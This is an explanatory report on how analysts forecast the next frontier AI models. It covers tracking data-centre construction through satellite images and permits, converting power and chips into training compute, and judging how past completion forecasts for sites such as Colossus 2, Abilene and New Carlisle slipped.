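# Forecasting the next frontier AI model from data-centre construction and benchmark trends

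## What is being forecast, and the steps from building site to released model

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. A handful of companies build them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Outsiders learn little about a model while it is in training, so they try to predict it from public evidence of two kinds. The first is the computing capacity that companies build and buy, much of it in very large data centres. The second is the rise in models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what an AI can do. A single benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they all score near the top of it, so forecasters prefer an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

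That index comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that also keeps a public database of AI data centres. Independent analysts such as Vladimir Nesov use the chips that companies plan to install to estimate how large future models could be. On prediction markets, traders bet on whether an event will happen by a set date, and the price is a running estimate of the probability.

The audience for this work includes public bodies, investors, grantmakers and AI laboratories. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) listed consultations with the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, the venture firm Sequoia Capital and the investment firm Bridgewater. The same review quotes Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, who called the timing of AI progress a key question for the organisation's AI grants. Google DeepMind applies a method closely related to the ECI to its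 own unreleased models.

### Four questions in one

"When is the next model coming?" bundles together four questions, and a forecaster can get one right and the others wrong.

A training run is the long computation that turns data into a model. A company can attempt a larger one once it has enough chips working together, and the timing depends on construction, electricity and hardware deliveries.

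The date when a model with a given score first exists depends on methods and data as well as chips, and developers can keep that date private. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, lists that model as unreleased, so customers could not use a capability that already existed.

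Executives decide when the public gets the model. They can hold back a finished model because of worrying safety test results or a shortage of chips to serve it, or release it sooner because a competitor has just launched.

Even when forecasters know who built a data centre, they cannot be sure which company will release the next frontier model. SpaceXAI owns the chips in the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. In the same table, Epoch AI projects that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will take the record for computing capacity in November 2027, but does not list who will own or use its chips.

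Forecasters often confuse the date a model first exists with its release date, partly because of the evidence available to them. Outsiders can score a model only if they can run it or if its developer publishes results, so a new record on a public index usually marks a release. The capability existed by that date but may have first appeared earlier.

### Compute, and the unit for counting chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training feeds the network examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths slightly. All of this is arithmetic done on chips. One arithmetic operation is called a FLOP (for "floating-point operation"), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the training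 compute of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 500 trillion trillion operations, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro, at 38 trillion operations a second, would take about 400,000 years to perform that many.

Training compute is a total, whereas a data centre's capacity is a rate, in FLOP per second, and confusing the two makes it easy to misread a construction announcement. The same site can produce a larger model by running for longer, and a site with twice the capacity can finish the same run in about half the time if the extra chips work as efficiently.

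Data centres hold different makes and generations of chip, so forecasters convert them all into one unit. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the conversion. Take each chip's peak speed from its data sheet, multiply by the number of chips, and divide by the H100's own peak of 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second:

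H100-equivalents = (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

In March 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that the operating part of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, could perform 5.04 × 10^20 operations a second. That is equivalent to about 255,000 H100s.

These speeds are for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a compact, fairly coarse format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. They are theoretical peaks, which real training does not reach. The unit also has no official definition. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, by another forecasting group, instead converts chips by "total processing performance", on which an H100 scores about 15,800. Comparing counts from two groups therefore requires checking which measure each used.

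### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text (and often images or sound) from a very large collection of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

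Post-training is everything developers then do to make the base model useful. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models like Anthropic's to solve science problems and write code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training also includes training a model to reason at length before it answers.

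The distinction matters to forecasters because the two stages turn computing into capability at different rates, as Epoch AI points out in a discussion of AI policy. The safety report adds that earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing while a model is in use. If so, the size of a new data centre is a weaker guide to the next model than it would have been in 2023.

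### From a field to a public model

The first step is to secure land and power. The supply of electricity largely determines where a big site goes, and in the United States companies have favoured states such as Texas, which have plentiful natural gas and lighter regulation. Much of this information is public. A developer normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and applications often include blueprints, an address and the number of buildings. But an application can't show whether the developer will carry out the plan. The developer of the Goodnight data centre in Texas, for example, cut its plans from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

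The buildings come next, and they are the easiest step to observe because satellites can photograph roofs going on and cooling units arriving. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power (enough for around a million American homes) ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Large sites open in stages, and companies do not always say so when they announce them. The announced figure may therefore be for a campus that is still years from completion.

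Data centres are much harder to track from outside once the chips are installed. Companies sometimes disclose what they have installed. More often, outsiders infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases and the number from the site's power supply. It can be harder to establish who uses the chips than how many there are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers instead. The terms for any one site are often secret. Epoch AI's database lists a user for 71 of its 96 data centres, with each attribution labelled confident, likely or speculative.

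AI laboratories use only some of their chips to train their next model. They use others to serve customers and run research experiments. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly equally between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. The balance differs between companies. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, with less than a third spent on serving customers. Chip sales are an even less reliable guide to how much computing a laboratory has for training, because the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an Epoch AI estimate.

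Outsiders can see almost nothing of pretraining. A satellite can show that a site has its cooling in place, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The run may also be spread over more than one site. Epoch AI guesses that companies will mostly keep each run in a single data centre for the next couple of years, though it calls this far from clear, and the safety report describes advances in spreading training across several. Researchers inside the laboratory can follow the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text, and use it to forecast how strong the model will be when pretraining ends. Laboratories rarely share such figures, as Kaplan acknowledges, although OpenAI published its own trend in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December.

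Post-training is equally hidden, and its length is harder to guess. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, which could take one round or many. They can also further train a model they have already released, without repeating pretraining. This makes it harder to forecast from construction, because a better model can appear without a new data centre or pretraining run.

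Safety testing overlaps with post-training. Developers test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and add safeguards where they find them or cannot rule them out. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so outsiders can read the rules in advance, but they generally cannot see when tests on a particular model begin or whether a bad result has delayed the model.

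Next, a company may release the model only to its own staff or a few private customers. Those customers may talk about it, but the safety report finds that outsiders know especially little about use inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that this is true across its industry and proposes, among other measures, that laboratories publish how they allocate their computing. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

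The date of general release is public. Anyone can then use the model through an app or a paid programming interface, or download it if the developer publishes the weights (the connection strengths set during training), and independent testers can run their benchmarks. But the dates of earlier steps and the amount of computing that went into the model may stay secret.

### Two ways to get to a date

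Forecasters get from this evidence to a prediction by two routes.

To forecast a model from data-centre capacity, a forecaster estimates how many H100-equivalents a company will have working by a certain month, converts that into the largest training run the company could complete, and adds time for the run itself, post-training and testing. The result is a date and a rough size for a model. Epoch AI says only that greater capacity at a single site "facilitates the training of more capable AI models". A dated forecast also depends on the company using the site for training, committing a large share of it to one run, and releasing the resulting model. The method works best for estimating when a larger run becomes possible, since each later step adds a delay that the forecaster must mostly guess.

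The other route skips the chain and extrapolates from the index scores of past record models (those that scored higher than any model already released when they came out). Forecasters fit a line through these scores, as Epoch AI does with the ECI, and the forecast is the date when the line reaches a chosen score. They don't need to know which data centre trained which model, but they have to assume that the mix of chips, methods and release decisions behind the past pace will keep producing the same pace. The line also doesn't show which company will set the record.

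Growth in computing capacity helped to produce the past rise in benchmark scores, so forecasts from data-centre construction and from benchmark trends partly depend on the same cause. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent forecasts would be. A long delay in construction could make both of them too early.

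## Watching data centres being built: satellite images, permits and completion dates

Forecasting from computing capacity requires knowing how many chips a site will hold and when they will start running. Companies publish this information irregularly, and they can announce capacity well before it is built. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's new site in Memphis, was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts (MW) of cooling, roughly a third of what a gigawatt (1,000 MW) would need.

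Epoch AI opened its public database of AI data centres in November 2025 to allow this kind of check. It began with 13 large American sites. By the end of November 2026 it covered 99, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*.

### From a picture to a number of chips

Analysts first have to find the site, using company announcements, news reports and other databases. Sometimes they find one data centre while looking for another, as when Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus. When analysts know only the county, they look for large buildings with features that warehouses lack: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

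Analysts then follow the site over time. Free Sentinel-2 satellite images arrive about every three days and are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs, though clouds can obscure the site. For finer detail, analysts buy or commission images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. These have a resolution of 30 centimetres or less per pixel, which is sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit.

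The fans matter because chips turn electricity into heat, and the site has to remove it. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a statistical model that estimates how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The electricity available to the computers follows from that:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

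The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

Permits are a second way to estimate a site's power. An air-quality permit usually lists the number and size of the backup generators, and developers often install enough to run the whole site. But the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than their peak load, so analysts check the estimate against other evidence.

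The next step is from power to chips. When it has to infer the type from the owner's purchases, Epoch AI assumes that chips start work one quarter after their sale. It then calculates:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each server. The IT overhead, usually set at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside the servers. The number of chips is then converted to H100-equivalents in the usual way.

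Colossus 2 is a good test of these steps because its owner later disclosed the actual figures. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, had counted 119 in August and reached the same figure. SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing then described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". The processors are equivalent to 278,000 H100s, or about 2.5 each. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to mean server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. The earlier estimates from chiller counts were within a fifth of that.

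### IT power and facility power

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and other overheads, and is always larger. Epoch AI converts one to the other with a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Unless there is better evidence, the estimates use a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. One gigawatt of facility power therefore leaves about 710 to 830 MW for the computers. Companies that announce a "gigawatt campus" sometimes mean facility power. At OpenAI's Abilene site, each building has about 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power.

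Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. More power also doesn't always mean more computing. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW of IT power and Abilene at 824 MW. But Abilene had the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle, because its Nvidia chips do more arithmetic per watt than Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

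### From a finished roof to a working site

For its study of construction times, Epoch AI dates three milestones at each site: when land clearing or construction visibly starts, when the site first operates, and when facility power reaches one gigawatt. The start of work is usually easy to see, but first operation is harder to date because a finished building looks much the same from above whether or not its chips are running.

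Analysts assume by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. This allows time to fit out the interior, install server racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing at that point, they wait for evidence of both before treating the building as operational.

Epoch AI's default of 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operations looks too short for the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates one finished roof to May 2025 and the start of operations in that group of buildings to December, about seven and a half months later. A later group at the site took about six months. At Abilene, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates Building 4's finished roof to September 2025 and its start of operations to May 2026. Some of these start dates are estimates, so the gaps are approximate, but all of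 them are longer than 150 days. For New Carlisle's two newest buildings, Epoch AI added four months to its usual five.

Other evidence, such as infrared footage and power generation, can help show how much of a site is operating. At Prometheus, where Meta houses some of its servers in large weatherproof tents, a drone filmed one group of six in infrared on 31 August 2026. The footage showed heat from the roof vents of only four tents. The gas plant beside them was running at about 69% of its capacity, close to the two-thirds that four of the six tents would need. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* therefore counted four as operational.

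### How large the errors are

Cooling product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, with the model's estimates falling between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had used the same figures to adjust the model, so this was not an independent test. It expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 MW would usually have between about 710 and 1,400 MW.

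Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can produce a much larger error. When analysts treated the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Standard Amazon buildings, including those at New Carlisle, have no obvious fans. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI instead relies on permits, generators and Amazon's own statements.

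Analysts can also identify a building's equipment correctly but misjudge its purpose. In April 2026 an industry expert told Epoch AI that five conventional data centres and one tent at Prometheus did not hold the AI chips it had assumed. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed all six from its estimate of the site's eventual capacity, which fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

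Even estimates of how much capacity is running today can be wrong. In spring 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed four of Abilene's eight buildings as operational. On 22 April Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was in use, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its date for the next two buildings from 1 April to late May, and its date for the last two from July to November.

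### How fast the largest site is growing

Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The trend was fitted to only ten data points, each marking a new capacity record. To test how much errors in the data could change the result, analysts randomly altered the dates and capacities and refitted the trend 1,000 times. Most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

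Revised estimates have removed two of those ten records, both held by Prometheus. The June data put the site at about 490,000 H100-equivalents in February and 760,000 in May, but Epoch AI now puts it at 419,000 in both months, behind New Carlisle. The trend has held up better. Extended to the end of November 2026, the June trend line gives about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.475 million Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2, then the largest site. That is only one data point, and the Colossus 2 estimate has a margin of error.

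IT power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI found that the record grew 2.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7), doubling about every ten months. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from better chips that do more arithmetic per watt. The power trend is based on only six records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. The sites that Epoch AI expects to set records in 2028 have only about half the power the trend implies, though it considers this weak evidence of a slowdown.

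At the time of that analysis, Colossus 2 held the record at about 950 MW. New Carlisle passed it in October 2026 with 1,037 MW and was still first in a late-November copy of Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, which listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Three days later, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW. The site is unlikely to have gained 300 MW in three days; the update probably reflected months of work. In August, Epoch AI had expected no further growth there until February 2027, so the new capacity still came earlier than forecast.

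Construction times vary more than the smooth trends suggest. Epoch AI (2025) reported in its November newsletter that companies could build a gigawatt site in two years or less. Of the three sites that have since reached one gigawatt of facility power, only Colossus 2 was built that quickly. It took about 15 and a half months from the start of land clearing, compared with the 12 that xAI had projected, and it had the advantage of an existing warehouse. New Carlisle took about 25 months and Abilene about 29.

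### How the completion dates turned out

When Epoch AI opened the database in November 2025, it said five sites would probably pass one gigawatt of facility power in 2026, and gave a month for each. It also forecast that the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin would be operational in March.

The newer records list IT power, which must be converted for a fair comparison. New Carlisle's permit for 2.3 gigawatts at full size implies a ratio of about 1.2, and Abilene's per-building figures imply about 1.4. For the other sites, the table gives ranges calculated with Epoch AI's two default ratios. The choice of ratio does not change which sites have reached one gigawatt.

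| Site and milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | Latest IT power | Equivalent facility power | Date reached | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 1 GW | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, 1 GW | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.5–1.7 GW | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Fayetteville), 1 GW | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW | Not reached, no further growth listed | More than 8 months so far |
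| Prometheus, 1 GW | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW | Not reached, projected for January–July 2027 | 8–14 months if the projection holds |
| Abilene, 1 GW | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | November 2026 (estimated) | 4 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 | 369 MW | 0.4–0.5 GW | April 2026 | 1 month |

All six dates slipped. If the errors were random, some sites should have been early, so the forecasts look biased towards optimism. They were also short-range forecasts. The New Carlisle date was only about two months away, and the site still missed it by two months. Epoch AI now expects its operational dates to be within six months of the actual date 80% of the time. It did not give that range for the November forecasts, but four of the six would fall inside it.

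Using the wrong unit would make the record look worse. New Carlisle did not reach one gigawatt of IT power until October, so comparing that date with the January forecast would give a delay of nine months instead of two.

The Fayetteville forecast was wrong mainly about the size of the site, which Epoch AI had called a borderline case. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the completion of all four buildings to June 2026, three months later than forecast, but their combined power is less than a gigawatt. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, and it is unclear whether Microsoft will use them. The Prometheus forecast was wrong about both size and timing, because some buildings turned out not to hold AI chips and others were late.

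For most sites, the "date reached" is an estimate by the organisation that made the forecast. The March date for New Carlisle assumes that its newer buildings took as long as the earlier ones. The evidence for Colossus 2 is stronger, because the size of the expansion comes from SpaceX's filing and estimates based on cooling and gas turbines agree with it. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, or 618 MW of IT power. That is about 880 MW of facility power, so the site needed at least one more building to pass a gigawatt. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI lists them as operational from 1 November, the date it had been projecting since April, but it bases this on how long an earlier building took.

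The Wisconsin result depends on what counts as the first phase. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the first building to 16 April, based on a Microsoft post. Oladimeji (2026), writing for the data-centre directory Baxtel, reports that the site's full status was unclear in April and that Microsoft confirmed it on 23 June. With the June date, the slip would be three months. The site was early by Microsoft's own schedule, and W.Media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) quoted the company as saying it was "fully operational". But in 2025 Microsoft had used "first phase" for both southern buildings, and Epoch AI does not expect the second until February 2027.

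Trackers can disagree even about the order in which sites will finish. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, noted that Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. On the dates above, New Carlisle came first, about three months ahead of Colossus 2.

### Why the dates slip

Lack of electricity is the clearest cause of delay in these records. By the end of August 2026, twelve tents in the northern part of Prometheus looked finished but had no power. Their power was to come from gas plants, one of which will not be ready until 2028. According to Cleanview, which tracks data centres with their own power plants, the Williams Companies is building two 200 MW plants for the campus, targeted for the third quarter of 2026. One was running at about two-thirds of capacity by the end of August. In early September the other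 had all its turbines in place, but none were operating. Epoch AI assumed that both would be at full power by 30 November and raised the site's capacity in its database to match, so the 676 MW in the table may still be too high.

Companies build their own power plants partly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but this brings permit problems. Cleanview reports that New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45-gigawatt plant for one of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate sites. Permit disputes can also threaten a site that is already running. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was operating gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without permits. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction to shut the turbines down. According to Cleanview, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function"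 without them. Colossus 2 kept growing that summer, but a court order could have reduced its usable capacity without any change visible in satellite images.

A building can also look complete from the outside while it is still being fitted out and tested. Two more of Abilene's buildings looked complete in March 2026, but the car parks beside them were emptier, which suggested that work inside was not finished. Oracle's post a month later indicated that the buildings were still not in use.

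Some completion dates slip because plans change. Microsoft redesigned the northern part of its Wisconsin site for nine buildings, and its contractors were regrading the land in May 2026. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the whole site to be operational by September 2027, but it now projects May 2028. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Such a change affects more than the timing of a forecast, because the new chips may now serve a different company's models.

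Financing problems are harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking. A company that struggles to raise such sums may slow construction or buy chips later. The histories of these six sites include no delay attributed to finance, but satellite images and permits would rarely reveal that cause.

Local votes against data centres can stop a project or an expansion, and Epoch AI lists political resistance among the things that could delay future sites. It does not attribute any of the six delays to a vote. All six sites were already under construction in November 2025, so local opposition is a greater threat to sites that still need approval.

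Completion dates for less prominent sites can slip further, partly because analysts check those sites less often. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the next phase of Amazon's site in Canton, Mississippi, in September. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* now gives the first quarter of 2028, at least 15 months later. That summer, the expected date for the first capacity at Google's Goodnight site in Texas also moved, from June to December 2026.

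### Which sites the method misses

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In its June analysis, it estimated 26% for the end of March. Much of the missing capacity is probably in data centres below 100 MW, which attract little news coverage but together have substantial capacity. Coverage is also weaker outside the United States. Many governments do not put permits online, and in some countries, including China, operators often put substations inside buildings, hiding one of the features analysts look for.

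Planned sites enter the database only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. This excludes many projects that will never be built, but it limits the database's coverage to about two or three years ahead.

Outsiders can check only part of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images. SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies and does not publish it.

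The missing half matters less for frontier models because analysts have concentrated on the largest sites. Epoch AI doubts that it has missed many bigger ones, though it thinks it has probably missed at least one that was once the largest. A training run spread over several campuses could also use more chips than any single site in the database holds, though by mid-2026 developers had trained only models below the frontier this way.

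## From chip orders to training runs: estimating a model's size and date

To estimate what model a site's chips could produce, a forecaster converts their rate of computing into a total:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Speed is in operations per second and duration in seconds. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves during the run. It is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out this method for estimating the compute of past models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%.

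For 16-bit arithmetic, an H100's peak is about 10^15 operations a second. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so at 40% utilisation one H100 performs:

10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^21 FLOP a month

With that rule of thumb, a forecaster can size a run in one line:

100,000 H100s × 3 months × 10^21 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

1,000,000 H100-equivalents × 4 months × 10^21 = 4 × 10^27 FLOP

The first result is slightly below the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI has described as the largest known training run. The second is eight times Grok 4's total, and OpenAI's Abilene site had about enough chips for a run of that size by the end of November 2026.

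If a developer publishes a model's size (its number of parameters, also called weights) and the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate training compute from those figures instead of from the chips. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the figures, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation, but outsiders rarely have them before a release.

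When developers disclose very little about a released model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI warns researchers to leave these estimates out of studies of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

### How far the answer can move

Developers can also train in an 8-bit format, FP8, which doubles an H100's peak speed and so doubles the rule of thumb to 2 × 10^21 FLOP a month. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents at 8-bit speeds, so a forecaster who multiplies its count by the 16-bit rule assumes that the site's chips, like the H100, run half as fast in 16-bit work. Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster at 8-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit, so a Rubin site listed at one million H100-equivalents would do 16-bit training at less than half the speed of a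 million real H100s. Epoch AI calls its conversions approximate, though it considers them most accurate for training.

The table below takes the example of one million H100-equivalents for four months and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None (16-bit, 40% utilisation, four months, whole site) | 4 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 8 × 10^27 |
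| Utilisation of 30% or 50% | 3 × 10^27 or 5 × 10^27 |
| Duration of three or nine months | 3 × 10^27 or 9 × 10^27 |
| One fifth or one half of the site | 0.8 × 10^27 or 2 × 10^27 |

Utilisation affects the estimate least. If every assumption errs in the same direction, the same site could produce a run of about 4.5 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP, a fifty-fold range that a more accurate chip count would barely narrow.

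When the developer of an existing model reports everything except utilisation, Epoch AI expects its estimate of the model's training compute to be within a factor of three of the truth 90% of the time. If it also has to guess the hardware and training time, the factor rises to 31. A forecast of a future run is usually closer to the second case.

The share of chips that goes to one run is especially hard to estimate. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would use about 20% of its computing capacity for training runs by the end of 2027. Vladimir Nesov's estimates imply that companies use between 15% and a third of their capacity for pretraining. Both figures are shares of a company's total computing capacity, so a company could stay within them and still devote a whole site to one model.

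A forecaster can also use the formula to estimate dates, by dividing the planned run's compute by the computing done each month. Suppose a company used all of the 1.475 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 in late November 2026 for a run of 10^28 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about three and a half months in 8-bit arithmetic and nearly seven in 16-bit. If it began on 1 January, pretraining would end in April or late July, and post-training and safety testing would follow.

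### Orders, contracts and filings

Companies commit to chips well before there is a finished building to photograph, so procurement can extend a forecast further into the future.

Chip makers' roadmaps show roughly what a future site could hold. In April 2025, AI 2027 used 16-bit speeds of 10^15 operations a second for the H100 and 2.5 × 10^15 for its successor, the B200, and projected 6 × 10^15 for Rubin, the next generation. It concluded that factories had enough capacity to make the processors through 2027, but that shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit growth in chip production to about 1.65 times a year. With chips also improving 1.35 times a year, it projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 2.25 times a year.

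That supply forecast was slightly low, judging by Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. The Rubin projection was too high because Nvidia put more of the improvement into 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov's figures imply about 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second.

A launch date on a roadmap is also a poor guide to when data centres will have the chips. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin by October 2026, but according to Epoch AI it had recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months after a sale before OpenAI can use the chips. Nesov assumes that companies need about a year after a system's release to install most of what they will buy. Installing the first large racks of Nvidia's Blackwell generation took longer. They came out in 2024, but companies did not complete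 gigawatt-scale sites with them until 2026.

Analysts who follow suppliers can sometimes see an order before the customer announces it. In early August 2025, SemiAnalysis told clients that 2026 orders for TPUs, the AI chips Google develops with Broadcom, had risen sharply. In September it named Anthropic as a buyer of at least one million TPUs. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal in October.

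The same kind of evidence can point to the wrong company. Broadcom revealed a new chip customer that September. It was Anthropic, but Counterpoint Research understood it to be OpenAI, with an order of about $10 billion. A forecaster who relied on Counterpoint's reading would have counted the chips towards OpenAI's next model instead of Anthropic's.

Supply agreements are firmer, but they often give a start date and a total capacity but no delivery schedule. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* noted that, under the terms in Broadcom's securities filing, Anthropic's access depends on its continued commercial performance.

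Announced capacity may be only partly financed. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The three companies closed the first $35 billion in financing in June 2026, for one gigawatt that Anthropic was already deploying. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would require about $700 billion in financing. The big cloud companies may also need more outside money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

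Suppliers' accounts help analysts estimate how many chips are leaving the factories. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s. The number of chips rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. Broadcom also gives investors a forecast for the following quarter. In September, Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reported that Broadcom expected $21.7 billion in revenue from AI chips.

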